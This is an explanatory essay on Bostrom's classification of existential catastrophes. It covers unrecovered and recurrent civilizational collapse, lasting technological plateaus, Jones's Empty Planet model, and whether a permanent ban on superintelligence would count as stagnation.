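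How much worse extinction is than a long stagnation depends on how large a future one expects. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have only one part in 10<sup>16</sup> of the life-years that Bostrom thinks biological humans could have across the accessible universe. On his larger estimates, then, immediate extinction and a very long stagnation lose almost exactly the same amount. For someone who doesn't count on settling space, those billion years on Earth are nearly all of the future that extinction would prevent.

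### Extinctions that would not be bad

Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad, all things considered. One could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Every premature extinction therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, including any that would be beneficial overall.

In 2002, Bostrom considered the possibility that people would become "illuminated" and commit collective suicide or stop having children, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes. He thought this unlikely. He would count collective suicide as an existential disaster only if it were a mistake, which it would not be if nonexistence is better than life, as Silenus told King Midas in Greek myth.

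Suppose that everyone freely stops having children and the last person dies peacefully at 95. Under the 2002 rule, whether this is a catastrophe depends on whether Silenus was right, so people who agree on all the facts may still disagree. Under the 2013 rule, it is extinction before maturity and therefore a catastrophe. The 2013 rule makes cases easier to classify, but it also means that maxipok favors preventing even a good extinction. Bostrom thinks humanity should ideally have the means to end its own existence, in the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favored a quick end. If humanity used those means wisely before reaching maturity, the result would still be an existential catastrophe by definition.

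The wording of the 2013 paper also fits awkwardly with this. Bostrom begins his discussion of seriousness by saying that a risk is a prospect that we evaluate negatively. By that standard, the prospect of a good extinction would not be an existential risk, even though the extinction itself would be an existential catastrophe.

People disagree about what exactly would be bad about extinction. Torres's *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) separates Going Extinct from Being Extinct. Nearly everyone thinks that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will, and Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) starts from this agreement. If humanity died out because people chose not to have children, nobody would have to die early, so the dispute in that case is mostly about whether it would be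 bad for there to be no more people.

Greaves gives several reasons why someone might deny that human extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. They might count only effects on particular people, or give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Some philosophers think the end of humanity would be a net gain because of the harm humans do to other animals.

This disagreement is a bigger problem for Greaves's broader definitions than for Bostrom's classes. Her definitions count a catastrophe as existential if it is about as bad as extinction or worse. As she acknowledges, this picks out terrible events only if extinction is terrible, and those who doubt that need another benchmark. Bostrom doesn't measure other catastrophes against extinction, so people who doubt that extinction is terrible can remove it from his list and still have reason to fear a permanent tyranny.

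## Permanent stagnation through collapse

A disaster can lead to permanent stagnation in two ways. In unrecovered collapse, humanity never regains the capabilities it lost. In recurrent collapse, it keeps rebuilding them and losing them again.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain today's global civilization. The definition has no numerical threshold, and large populations may survive such a collapse.

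### Why would nobody rebuild?

Bostrom thinks people would probably rebuild eventually, even after a global thermonuclear war. Anyone who describes a permanent collapse therefore has to explain both why civilization would collapse and why it would never recover.

The obstacle to recovery also has to last. If natural hazards have at most a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of killing off a surviving population, the upper limit mentioned in the discussion of extinction, survivors could expect to last at least 870,000 years. A 10,000-year delay in rebuilding would therefore be far too short to make stagnation permanent.

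Bostrom suggests three possible obstacles.

A collapse could become permanent if a critical resource is gone. In 2002 Bostrom worried that a high-tech civilization would use up the most easily exploitable coal, oil and minerals. If a disaster then destroyed its technology, the survivors would start from worse conditions than their ancestors had. He added that surviving information about the technology could partly make up for this.

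*The gene pool degenerates irreversibly.* In 2002, Bostrom considered whether people might evolve to be less intelligent and more fertile, because intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated in some places. He thought this unlikely because measured IQ had been rising for a century, parents would soon be able to choose genes for their children, and natural evolution is very slow. The last two reasons would be much weaker after a collapse, since survivors would have no genetic engineering and plenty of time to evolve. But a collapse would also end the modern way of life that was supposed to cause the trend.

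*Someone makes a destructive discovery that nobody can eradicate.* Tiny groups could then bring down any civilization. This would prevent recovery only if people in a ruined society could use the discovery. If they needed a modern laboratory, civilization could recover until it had laboratories again, and the result would be recurrent collapse.

In 2009 Bostrom wrote that it is hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but could never rebuild from. He was describing what he could imagine, and he offered little evidence about recovery. Others have since tried to estimate how recovery would go.

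### Restarting industry without easy coal

Making steel, brick, mortar and cement takes large amounts of heat, which today comes mostly from fossil fuels. Rodriguez looked at this problem in a draft written in 2019 and 2020 under the supervision of Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization from scratch. She later published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

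She argues that enough accessible coal remains for at least one more industrial revolution. In 2018 a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice what all of Great Britain produced in 1850. Survivors with picks and carts would dig far less coal than modern machines do, but they wouldn't need deep shafts to reach it. She is much less sure that the resources would last through many collapses.

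Charcoal could replace some of the coal and burns hotter, but it takes a lot of land. A hectare of coppiced woodland, where people cut trees back and let them regrow, yields about as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. Matching British coal output in 1850 would take 5 to 10 million hectares, or roughly a fifth to two fifths of the land in Great Britain. People would need much of that land for food.

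In a 2015 essay quoted in Slashdot's *Can Civilization Reboot Without Fossil Fuels?*, Dartnell concluded that a slow mechanization powered by renewable electricity and sustainably grown plant matter "might be possible after all. Then again, it might not." The philosopher William MacAskill is more confident. In a passage quoted in the forum essay *fruit picking as an existential risk*, he puts his credence in recovery from a severe catastrophe at 95 percent or more with current natural resources, and below 90 percent if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

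Bostrom's definition of technological maturity has no deadline, so even a very slow reindustrialization would count as a recovery. Depleted fossil fuels would make a collapse permanent only if wood, water, wind and sunlight could never support an advanced industry. None of these writers shows that, and the main effect of losing easily mined coal is probably to delay recovery.

### What survivors would know

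Survivors would have a large advantage over the first people to industrialize, because they would know it can be done and could find examples everywhere. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 900,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons. About 80,000 are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books and microfiche could last for centuries in a dry climate.

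She also gives two examples of people who lost a skill even though they could still see what it had produced. The inhabitants of one island in the Vanuatu archipelago forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck for generations. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't recover it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Libraries should make such losses rarer, but books can't teach every practical skill. Books also help only if people read and copy them before they rot, so a recovery that takes thousands of years couldn't rely on them.

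Scrap metal would also be plentiful for survivors who rebuilt quickly but scarce for those who rebuilt slowly. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, notes that many metals may be easier to get than before, because people have already refined them and survivors need only melt them again. A reply in *fruit picking as an existential risk* is that much of this metal would corrode into scattered particles within perhaps 500 years.

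### The record of past collapses

Archaeologists have good evidence that populations recover from local disasters. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 16 regions over 30,000 years, using the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of population. They found 154 downturns in which the index fell significantly below the expected growth curve. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and in about a third of them the index fell by more than half. Populations that had more frequent downturns lost less in later ones and recovered better.

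These results are limited evidence about a global collapse. Riris and colleagues left out studies that reported no downturns, and their index measures activity, not technology. Most of the downturns also ended, by the statistical definition, before the index had returned to its starting level.

Jehn combines this study with others to estimate how long it would take to get from hunting and gathering back to an industrial society under good conditions:

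| Step | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | Near Eastern archaeology and the longest population downturns |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | Growth curves for 23 regional histories |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn is fairly confident about the middle step, which different peoples completed independently, but much less confident about industrialization, which arguably began only once, in Great Britain.

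Rodriguez uses a different method and gets a wider range. She guesses that the conditions for an industrial revolution take an average of 10,000 years to arise after farming begins, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then assumes that surviving knowledge and materials would make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years under the first guess and 1,000 to 33,000 under the second. Using the same natural extinction rate, she puts the odds of recovery at 97 to 99.99 percent.

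Those odds are less reassuring than they look because they assume that recovery is possible. They measure only the chance that natural hazards won't kill the survivors before the expected date of recovery. The draft can't establish whether some obstacle would permanently prevent recovery, which is what matters for an unrecovered collapse.

Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. If warming prevented farming for 200,000 years, survivors would have up to a 20 percent chance of dying out from natural causes before farming became possible again. Extreme warming is probably the best candidate for an obstacle that lasts long enough to make a collapse permanent, but it would have to make farming impossible everywhere.

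Every past collapse was local, which is the biggest gap in the historical record. Bostrom points out that other advanced societies could carry on where the failed ones stopped, but after a global collapse there would be none left to do so. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse that uses a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years, Kemp argues that a modern global collapse would probably be long-lasting and worse than any before it.

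There is strong evidence that people can return to farming and cities when the climate allows it, and much weaker evidence that they can return to industry. But the known obstacles to industry seem more likely to delay its return than to prevent it permanently.

### Recurrent collapse and its three conditions

If people do rebuild, they may fall again. For this to happen over and over, Bostrom thinks, a special kind of cause is necessary:

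- It must be strong enough to bring about the total collapse of global civilization.
- It must be too weak to cause human extinction.
- It must plausibly recur each time civilization reaches a certain level, even though conditions vary at random and each civilization can try to learn from earlier failures.

Suppose that every civilization with advanced biology soon discovers how a few people can make a pathogen that kills 99 percent of humanity. Isolated groups survive, and their descendants take 5,000 years to regain advanced biology, and then it happens again. The first condition is easily met. The second requires some people to survive every time, and a pathogen that kills 99 percent in one cycle might kill everyone in the next. The third is even harder to meet because every new civilization has to fail in the same way. One of them might find warnings from its predecessors, develop vaccines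 before anyone makes the weapon, or have a government that can control the research.

Bostrom argued in 2009 that permanent stagnation through collapse would require a carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism, like a thermostat, to keep civilization within a narrow band of development. He expected humanity to leave that band eventually, either by becoming a stable advanced civilization or by being permanently destroyed.

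The arithmetic supports him. If humanity has a 10 percent chance of leaving the band in each cycle, the share of histories still cycling after 50 cycles is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 percent. With cycles of 5,000 years, that takes 250,000 years. Other chances give very different results:

| Chance of leaving per cycle | Still cycling after 10 cycles | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost none |
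| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Recurrent collapse can therefore last a million years only if the chance of leaving this pattern is very low in every cycle. Natural hazards alone could cause extinction in up to 0.6 percent of 5,000-year cycles, so the bottom row is realistic only if the true natural risk is well below that limit.

A history that leaves the band upward has not suffered an existential catastrophe. If the 10 percent chance of leaving the band in each cycle is split evenly between escape and destruction, half of all histories eventually reach maturity. Only about a quarter of 1 percent go through 50 cycles and then end in destruction, the pattern Bostrom counts as recurrent collapse.

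This calculation assumes that we know the chance of escape per cycle. Suppose instead that we are 99 percent sure it is 10 percent, with a 1 percent chance that some trap makes it 1 in 10,000. Then the chance that civilization is still cycling after 50 cycles is about 1.5 percent, and the trap accounts for two thirds of that. Recurrent collapse lasting that long is still unlikely, but the 1 percent doubt makes it about three times as likely as it would be if we were sure of the 10 percent.

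### Two models of repeated collapse

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures, running each one 200 times. In the model, technology grows each year while resources shrink. Civilization collapses when the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. A collapsed civilization loses some of its technology, lies dormant for a number of years, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

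In the future called Ouroboros, civilization has 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. After 70 dormant years it restarts with 35 percent of the original stock, or 280 units, which last another 215 years. It collapses again around year 900.

Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. The results depended most on how fast people used up resources and how much they had after each collapse, except in one future where random disasters mattered most. Blanco and colleagues chose these parameters to fit each story rather than estimating them from history. They also assumed that recovery always comes and always restores the same fraction of the original stock. Nobody in the model learns from a collapse or reaches maturity. The model therefore meets Bostrom's third condition by assumption and is not evidence that real civilizations would meet it.

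*Fruit picking as an existential risk* gives a reason why escape might get harder with each cycle. Every civilization uses the resources that are easiest to reach, so the next one develops more slowly and spends longer in the period when it can destroy itself but hasn't yet settled other star systems. If the annual risk of collapse is *r*, and a civilization with our resources needs *N* years to get through this period, the *k*th civilization's chance of success is (1 − *r*) raised to the power *N* × *f*<sup>*k*−1</sup>, where *f* is the factor by which each collapse slows the next civilization down.

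With a risk of 0.1 percent a year and a period of 120 years, the second civilization has an 84 percent chance of success if *f* is about 1.4, 62 percent if *f* is 4, and 15 percent if *f* is 16. If *f* is 4, the third civilization has only a 15 percent chance and the fourth almost none, so about a third of histories with one collapse never succeed, however often people rebuild.

This explains endless failure better than a cause that simply happens to recur. But nobody knows the value of *f*, and the chance of success is unlikely to keep shrinking by that factor forever. Sunlight and wind don't run out, and forests grow back. Once a civilization lives mainly on such resources, the next one should face about the same difficulty, and the chance of success would stop falling.

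### Why are we in the first cycle?

Bostrom mentions another difficulty for the idea of recurrent collapse. We live in the first technological cycle on Earth, which would be surprising if civilizations commonly went through many cycles with similar population sizes.

Suppose there will be either one cycle or fifty equally populous ones, and you start out thinking these equally likely. Everybody lives in the first cycle if there is only one, but only 2 percent of people do if there are fifty. If you reason as though you were a random sample of all the people who will ever live, finding yourself in the first cycle should make you about 98 percent confident that there will be only one.

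The argument is weaker if later cycles have fewer people. If each had a tenth as many as ours, your confidence would rise only to about 85 percent. In any history that does have fifty cycles, the people in the first cycle could reason the same way and would be wrong.

It is controversial whether we should reason as if we were random samples. Reasoning this way leads to the Doomsday argument, according to which our early place in history is evidence that humanity will die out fairly soon. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that this argument may be theoretically sound but that our situation doesn't meet some of its conditions. Some philosophers also think that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. That would make fifty cycles fifty times as likely to begin with, which would exactly cancel the effect of reasoning like a random sample.

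Bostrom cautiously concludes that extinction or transformation may be more likely than one would naively suppose. The case for transformation seems shaky, because if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, our place near the beginning is even more surprising than a place in the first of fifty cycles. The reasoning supports a transformed future only if it contains few people or if its inhabitants are so different from us that we shouldn't count ourselves in the same group. At most, the puzzle is a reason to think recurrent collapse less likely, by an amount that depends on unsettled questions about probability.

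### How long is permanent?

Bostrom's definition sets no length of time after which a collapse counts as permanent, so a dark age of 100,000 years doesn't qualify if people then rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover. Capacities may stay reduced for centuries while recovery remains possible, and recovery doesn't have to recreate today's institutions and technologies.

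People 3,000 years into a collapse could not tell from its length whether it was permanent. They could only estimate their chances of recovery from the climate, the resources around them and what they still knew.

In 2009 Bostrom called a recoverable breakdown of global civilization "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He did not mean that it would be minor for the people in it, and suggested that perhaps we should regard both recoverable and existential catastrophes as unimaginably bad. But he classifies catastrophes by where humanity ends up, and a gap of 5,000 years, like the far longer delays he calls brief, makes almost no difference to that if people then continue as before.

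After a collapse, development might not continue as before. On the figures in *fruit picking as an existential risk*, our civilization has a 96 percent chance of success if the annual risk is 0.1 percent and only 40 years of danger remain. If a collapse made development 16 times slower, the next civilization would have a 15 percent chance. The collapse would destroy 84 percent of our prospects, which is between the two thresholds Greaves suggests for an existential catastrophe. In Bostrom's scheme, it would still be only a setback if the next civilization succeeded.

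## Permanent stagnation through a lasting plateau

Humanity could also stagnate without a disaster or any other event to mark the change. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below technological maturity, and never resumes. Growth could slow from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, then to a tenth of a percent, and then stop, while most people lived better than their grandparents had. The geographer Jared Diamond calls it "creeping normalcy" when people accept a slow change because each step is too small to notice, though they would have resisted the same change all at once. Bostrom mentions the idea in connection with collapse, but it applies to a plateau at least as well.

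Progress would have to stop, though, not just slow down. If productivity grew 0.01 percent a year, it would take about 7,000 years to double, and nobody would notice the change within a lifetime. But after 100,000 years it would have risen about 22,000-fold. Humanity has no deadline for reaching maturity, so even this civilization would not have stagnated permanently.

### Stasis now, or a ceiling later

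In 2009 Bostrom distinguished between staying close to the present level forever and continuing to advance for a while before leveling off.

Bostrom finds permanent stasis at today's level implausible because it would mean that humanity has just reached its final condition, during a period of exceptionally fast change. The historian Vaclav Smil thinks the past six generations have brought the most rapid and profound change in 5,000 years of recorded history. Stasis would also break with long-term trends. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100.

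Some important technologies are also already foreseeable, such as control over the biochemistry of aging. Someone whose yearly risk of dying stayed as low as it is at 20 could expect to live for about 1,000 years. Bostrom suggests that people who doubt such predictions should ask whether they think the technology is impossible or merely distant. A technology that is too hard to develop in the next 50 years may still be achievable within 10,000.

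These arguments show that progress is unlikely to stop just now. They give us much less reason to think it won't stop in 300 years, so a plateau at a somewhat higher level is more plausible, though something would still have to cause it.

### Could nature or complexity stop progress?

Physical law is the simplest possible cause of a lasting plateau. But Bostrom writes that the laws of our universe appear to permit a posthuman condition, the standard he was still using in 2009, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to developing the necessary technology.

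Perhaps the technology is possible but too difficult. If the difficulty is a long series of manageable steps, people only need more time. It would cause a permanent plateau only if people couldn't break the problem into such steps. Every route would have to require an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, so that nobody could build it by trial and error or from separately tested parts.

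Some writers think complexity creates barriers of this sort. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that attempts to make a complex system safer often backfire because safety mechanisms add complexity. For example, more guards at a site mean more people whom attackers might recruit. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued that software development has run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom finds problems with each of these arguments. He adds that even if some technologies face insuperable barriers, a plateau would require such barriers in biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other field that could transform the human condition.

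The barrier might instead lie in how societies work. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter attributes past collapses to diminishing returns on additional bureaucracy, infrastructure and military operations. To explain a plateau, his theory would have to be changed so that societies stop advancing instead of collapsing. Bostrom also doubts that the relevant technologies require social organization much more complex than ours.

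Bostrom's 2013 definitions make these explanations weaker still, because a barrier that no effort could overcome would lower the feasible maximum rather than keep humanity below it. A plateau is therefore more likely to have a social cause.

### Giving up technology

People might stop on purpose, or create institutions and attitudes that block development without anyone intending it. Bostrom thinks that a plausible account of such relinquishment has to explain several things:

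- *Motive:* how enough unwillingness arises to overcome what looks like an inexorable process of research and innovation.
- *Reach:* how the decision takes effect worldwide, so that no country and no underground movement can continue the research.
- *Duration:* how the policy survives for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
- *Means:* how all this happens without methods, such as mind control, that would themselves bring about a posthuman condition.

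People could halt technological development out of fear. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares research to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, meaning a technology that is easy to make, does enormous damage and allows no effective defense. He defines a vulnerable world as one where civilization is almost certainly devastated by default once technology reaches a certain level. People who believed they lived in such a world would have good reason to stop short of that level.

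It is harder to explain why a plateau would last. If the world's commitment had a 1 percent chance of breaking down in any given century, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000. Every new generation would have to accept a voluntary policy, and any one of them could end it.

The restriction on means matters less than it once did. In 2009, Bostrom contrasted a plateau with a posthuman condition, and a world under mind control might well count as posthuman. In 2013, he contrasted a plateau with technological maturity instead. A government could control everyone's brain chemistry and still be very far from the best possible energy production, medicine or spacecraft.

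### A regime that nobody can overthrow

In 2013, Bostrom illustrated plateauing with a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He added that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. The rulers could use surveillance to find anyone planning a revolt or doing secret research, and could perhaps use neurochemical manipulation to remove the desire to do either.

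In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom described how artificial intelligence could strengthen such rulers. Governments have been able to collect phone calls and social media posts for a couple of decades, but couldn't do much with most of it. With AI they could analyze everybody's political opinions, combine the results with facial recognition and credit card records, and send each citizen tailored persuasive messages. He thinks a sufficiently powerful regime might make itself immune to overthrow this way.

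Rulers might block technology out of conviction. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that came to dominate the world, and cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of this type. Rulers who only wanted to keep their position might also have reason enough to stop new technology, because it can upset existing powers.

Such a regime could also begin as a safety measure. If there is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, the world may need to monitor everyone or censor dangerous knowledge indefinitely. Bostrom warns that, without adequate safeguards, coordination strong enough to do this would itself create a serious risk of permanent stagnation.

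A regime like this makes relinquishment much easier to explain, because only the rulers need to choose it and no country lies outside their control. Bostrom therefore thinks a plateau might be somewhat more durable than recurrent collapse. In a cycle of collapses, civilization keeps changing and could break out at any peak, whereas a static order can keep recreating the conditions that sustain it. But he thinks that the longer the period considered, the more likely something is to break the pattern, either upward or downward.

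A permanent form of government would not by itself be a plateau. After the Cold War, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy is the final form of government. Bostrom points out that this could be true even if technology went on to transform the general condition of intelligent life.

The technology of control can also be too advanced for the case to count as stagnation. Suppose the rulers rely on a superintelligent system that could quickly invent anything they asked for. Their world already counts as technologically mature, even if nobody ever requests the technologies, so the case belongs under flawed realization. A plateau of this kind therefore requires rulers with enough technology to prevent every revolt but not enough to develop the rest quickly, which is a much narrower range of cases than "permanent dictatorship" suggests.

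### Running out of researchers

Progress could also stop without anyone opposing it. *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) examines what happens to living standards if the world's population shrinks. A stable population requires slightly more than two children per woman. Jones cites 2019 United Nations figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy.

Population matters because many people can use the same idea at once. An hour of a surgeon's time can help you or me, but everyone can use the invention of a vaccine, as Jones explained in a 2021 talk. Each person's income therefore depends on the total stock of knowledge, and how fast that stock grows depends on how many people there are to have ideas.

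His simplified model has three equations:

- *Y* = *A*<sup>σ</sup>*N*. Total output *Y* depends on the stock of knowledge *A* and the number of people *N*.
- Growth rate of *A* = α*N*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>. More people produce more ideas, but if β is above zero, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.
- *N* = *N*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−η*t*</sup>. The population shrinks at a constant rate η.

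Suppose the population falls by 1 percent a year. Every year fewer people look for ideas, so knowledge grows by a smaller percentage than the year before. The gains shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to a finite amount, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Knowledge and income per person therefore both approach a ceiling. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

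With income growing at 1 percent a year to begin with and the population falling at 1 percent, Jones finds that income eventually levels off at about 2.7 times its present level if ideas do not get harder to find. With realistic estimates of how quickly they do get harder, it levels off only 60 to 90 percent above the present. His formulas give these results for other rates of decline:

| Population decline per year | Final income if ideas stay equally easy to find | Final income if ideas get harder to find |
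|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 times today's | 1.9 to 2.5 times today's |
| 1% | 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| 2% | 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

If ideas get harder to find, half of the remaining rise comes within 85 to 133 years at a decline of half a percent a year, and within about 50 to 75 years at 1 percent. (Jones appears to give the longer times for a 1 percent decline, but his formula produces them for half a percent.)

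Jones also considers whether society could avoid this by encouraging larger families. Parents do not receive most of the benefit of their children's ideas, so they may have fewer children than would be best for everyone. If society corrects this early enough, population and living standards can both keep growing, an outcome Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos. If it waits too long, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because each extra child then adds too few new ideas to justify having enough children for the population to grow. In his calibration, it is too late once productivity growth drops below 0.1 percent a year.

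### Does a shrinking population produce a plateau?

Jones's result is not quite a plateau in Bostrom's sense, because a population that never stops falling ends in human extinction before maturity. If today's eight billion people declined by 1 percent a year, fewer than a million would remain after 900 years, and nobody after about 2,300. If the decline stopped, the remaining people would have new ideas again, so a low population only delays progress. Jones notes that with a constant population, living standards in his model rise without bound, though ever more slowly.

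A true plateau needs something more, such as a loss of knowledge. Jones assumes that people never forget ideas, but he acknowledges that some fundamental ideas disappeared when the civilizations that held them declined. If a small, stable population lost a fixed share of its knowledge every year, its knowledge would grow only until the losses matched the gains, and then level off. The economist Michael Kremer, whom Jones cites, noted that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years. But he thought such episodes were probably of limited importance for the world as a whole, and a society with good libraries and computers should forget much less.

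A weak market could have a similar effect. In a model by the economist Paul Romer, research requires a population large enough to make inventions profitable. A small society might therefore stop doing research, although publicly funded scientists or curious amateurs could restart it.

Sasaki and Hoshida found in 2017 that income can keep rising as the population falls, using a model in which fewer and fewer people share the same capital, such as machines and buildings. Jones replies that they assume capital never wears out. In reality it loses perhaps 3 to 5 percent of its value a year, while populations shrink by 1 percent or less, so capital per person would not keep growing.

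Differences in fertility are a stronger objection to a decline lasting thousands of years. Jones mentions that the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel has had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose that a group making up 1 percent of the world grows by 1 percent a year while everyone else declines by 1 percent. After about 230 years the group would be half of the population, and the total would start to grow again. This assumes that children keep their parents' habits, which is uncertain over a few generations. But over tens of thousands of years, a single group that kept them would be enough to end the decline.

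Societies can also find more researchers among the people they have. The For Our Posterity blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* summarizes another paper by Jones, in which he points to talent that the world has missed in China and India and among women. Recruiting them could postpone the standstill for a long time, but not indefinitely, because the share of people working in research cannot exceed 100 percent.

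### What automated research changes

Jones does not present the Empty Planet as a forecast. He allows that automation and artificial intelligence could help us produce enough ideas for growth to continue even as the population declines.

The effect of automation on his result depends on whether machines can replace human researchers or only assist them. If machines can replace them entirely, they count as part of *N* in the equation for knowledge, and a constant number of machines would keep knowledge growing even with no people. If every discovery needs some human work, the outcome depends on how well machines can compensate for missing people. When people and machines contribute equally and can partly substitute for each other, research effort keeps growing as long as the number of machines grows faster than the population shrinks. When each project needs a fixed minimum of human work,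 knowledge again approaches a ceiling.

Partial automation therefore weakens the premise that ideas come only from people, but only full automation would remove it. The economic route would produce a lasting plateau only if research kept requiring people for thousands of years, or if humanity gave up the machines that automate it.

### Would a permanent ban on superintelligence be a plateau?

A ban on a single technology usually leaves other routes to the same capabilities. A permanent ban on one kind of reactor, for example, would hardly keep humanity far below its maximum level of capability. But superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in practically every field, could help invent nearly everything else. Bostrom also counts the ability to create superintelligent minds among the capabilities of a mature civilization. If humanity could never lift a ban on creating such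 minds, its condition would therefore normally count as plateauing.

Bostrom has become more concerned about this possibility. He told UnHerd in 2023 that it would be "tragic" if we never developed advanced AI, and that all paths to really great futures lead through machine superintelligence. He feared a "permafrost" in which AI became so stigmatized that nobody could say anything positive about it. He still considered this unlikely, though less so than a year earlier, and he wanted somewhat more concern about AI risk than there was. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, he raised the worry only in about the last fifth of it.

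Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to the problem and warns that a brief pause in AI development could harden into a "de facto permaban". He suggests two ways in which this might happen without anyone deciding on it:

- *People repeatedly put off an unpleasant moment.* Like a swimmer who keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water, decision-makers might think "not today" every time the launch date came around.
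- *The decision-makers change but their interests do not.* People who are neither very old nor very ill may prefer to wait a few decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new group in the same position may have its own reasons for delay.

Competition would probably prevent endless postponement, in his view. The danger is greater if one dominant actor or an international body controls the timing.

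How a pause comes about also affects how likely it is to become permanent. If the leading developer slows down to take extra precautions, the pause ends when competitors catch up. A government moratorium can outlast its usefulness, especially if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. A worldwide prohibition with tight enforcement is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom adds that the enforcement could also lead toward global totalitarianism. Under looser enforcement, development continues in secret or in the least cooperative states.

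People who want to slow AI down differ on how long the slowdown should last. *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes a long-term global moratorium from other ways of slowing AI by its intended length. Such a moratorium would need much stronger enforcement than international law now allows, would have to bind private actors as well as states, and would probably rely on advanced but narrow AI for monitoring. Some people want a halt until there is global agreement that AI is safe, and accept that such agreement might never come. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay.

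Although these proposals have no end date, each would be a plateau only if humanity could no longer lift the ban and reach maturity afterwards. A treaty that every generation renews for 5,000 years and then drops is a delay, but a ban officially limited to 10 years would begin a plateau if no one could ever remove its enforcers.

The historical record is too short to settle how likely a plateau is to be permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that governments later wrote into law as indefinite bans. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, both ended. An indefinite ban is only a law with no expiry date, and no modern ban has existed long enough to show that it could last tens of thousands of years.

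A long delay could also end in extinction instead of a plateau. Bostrom told UnHerd that if people decided to wait a thousand years for AI, civilization would be unlikely to stay on track that long. Advanced synthetic biology, for instance, might destroy it first. So the risk of a long ban depends on whether people can lift it and on what other dangers they face while they wait.

Bostrom's recent case for fairly short waits rests on more than the danger of stagnation. In his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he considers only the interests of people now alive, for whom a delay of 50 years can mean death. He says in a forum version that he left the analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk for future work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. But someone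 can reject Bostrom's timetable and still agree with him that a permanent halt would be a great loss.

Even from the perspective of people now alive, Bostrom finds that never launching superintelligence is best in one situation, when the initial risk is extremely high and further safety work hardly reduces it. If that remained true forever, a permanent plateau would be the sensible choice.

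## Whether a comfortable plateau counts as a catastrophe

Suppose that progress stops permanently about 300 years from now. From then on a billion people live on Earth at any one time, at peace, in good health and under a government they approve of. Each generation lives as well as the one before. After a billion years the brightening sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and the last people die. By then about 10<sup>16</sup> people have lived good lives, more than a million times as many as are alive today.

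Bostrom classes this plateau as permanent stagnation, because humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. That makes it an existential catastrophe, as a nuclear war that killed everyone next year would be, and he regards the two kinds of outcome as comparably serious because 10<sup>16</sup> lives are only one part in 10<sup>16</sup> of his lower bound for the biological lives possible in the accessible universe. That bound comes from the star counts described under technological maturity.

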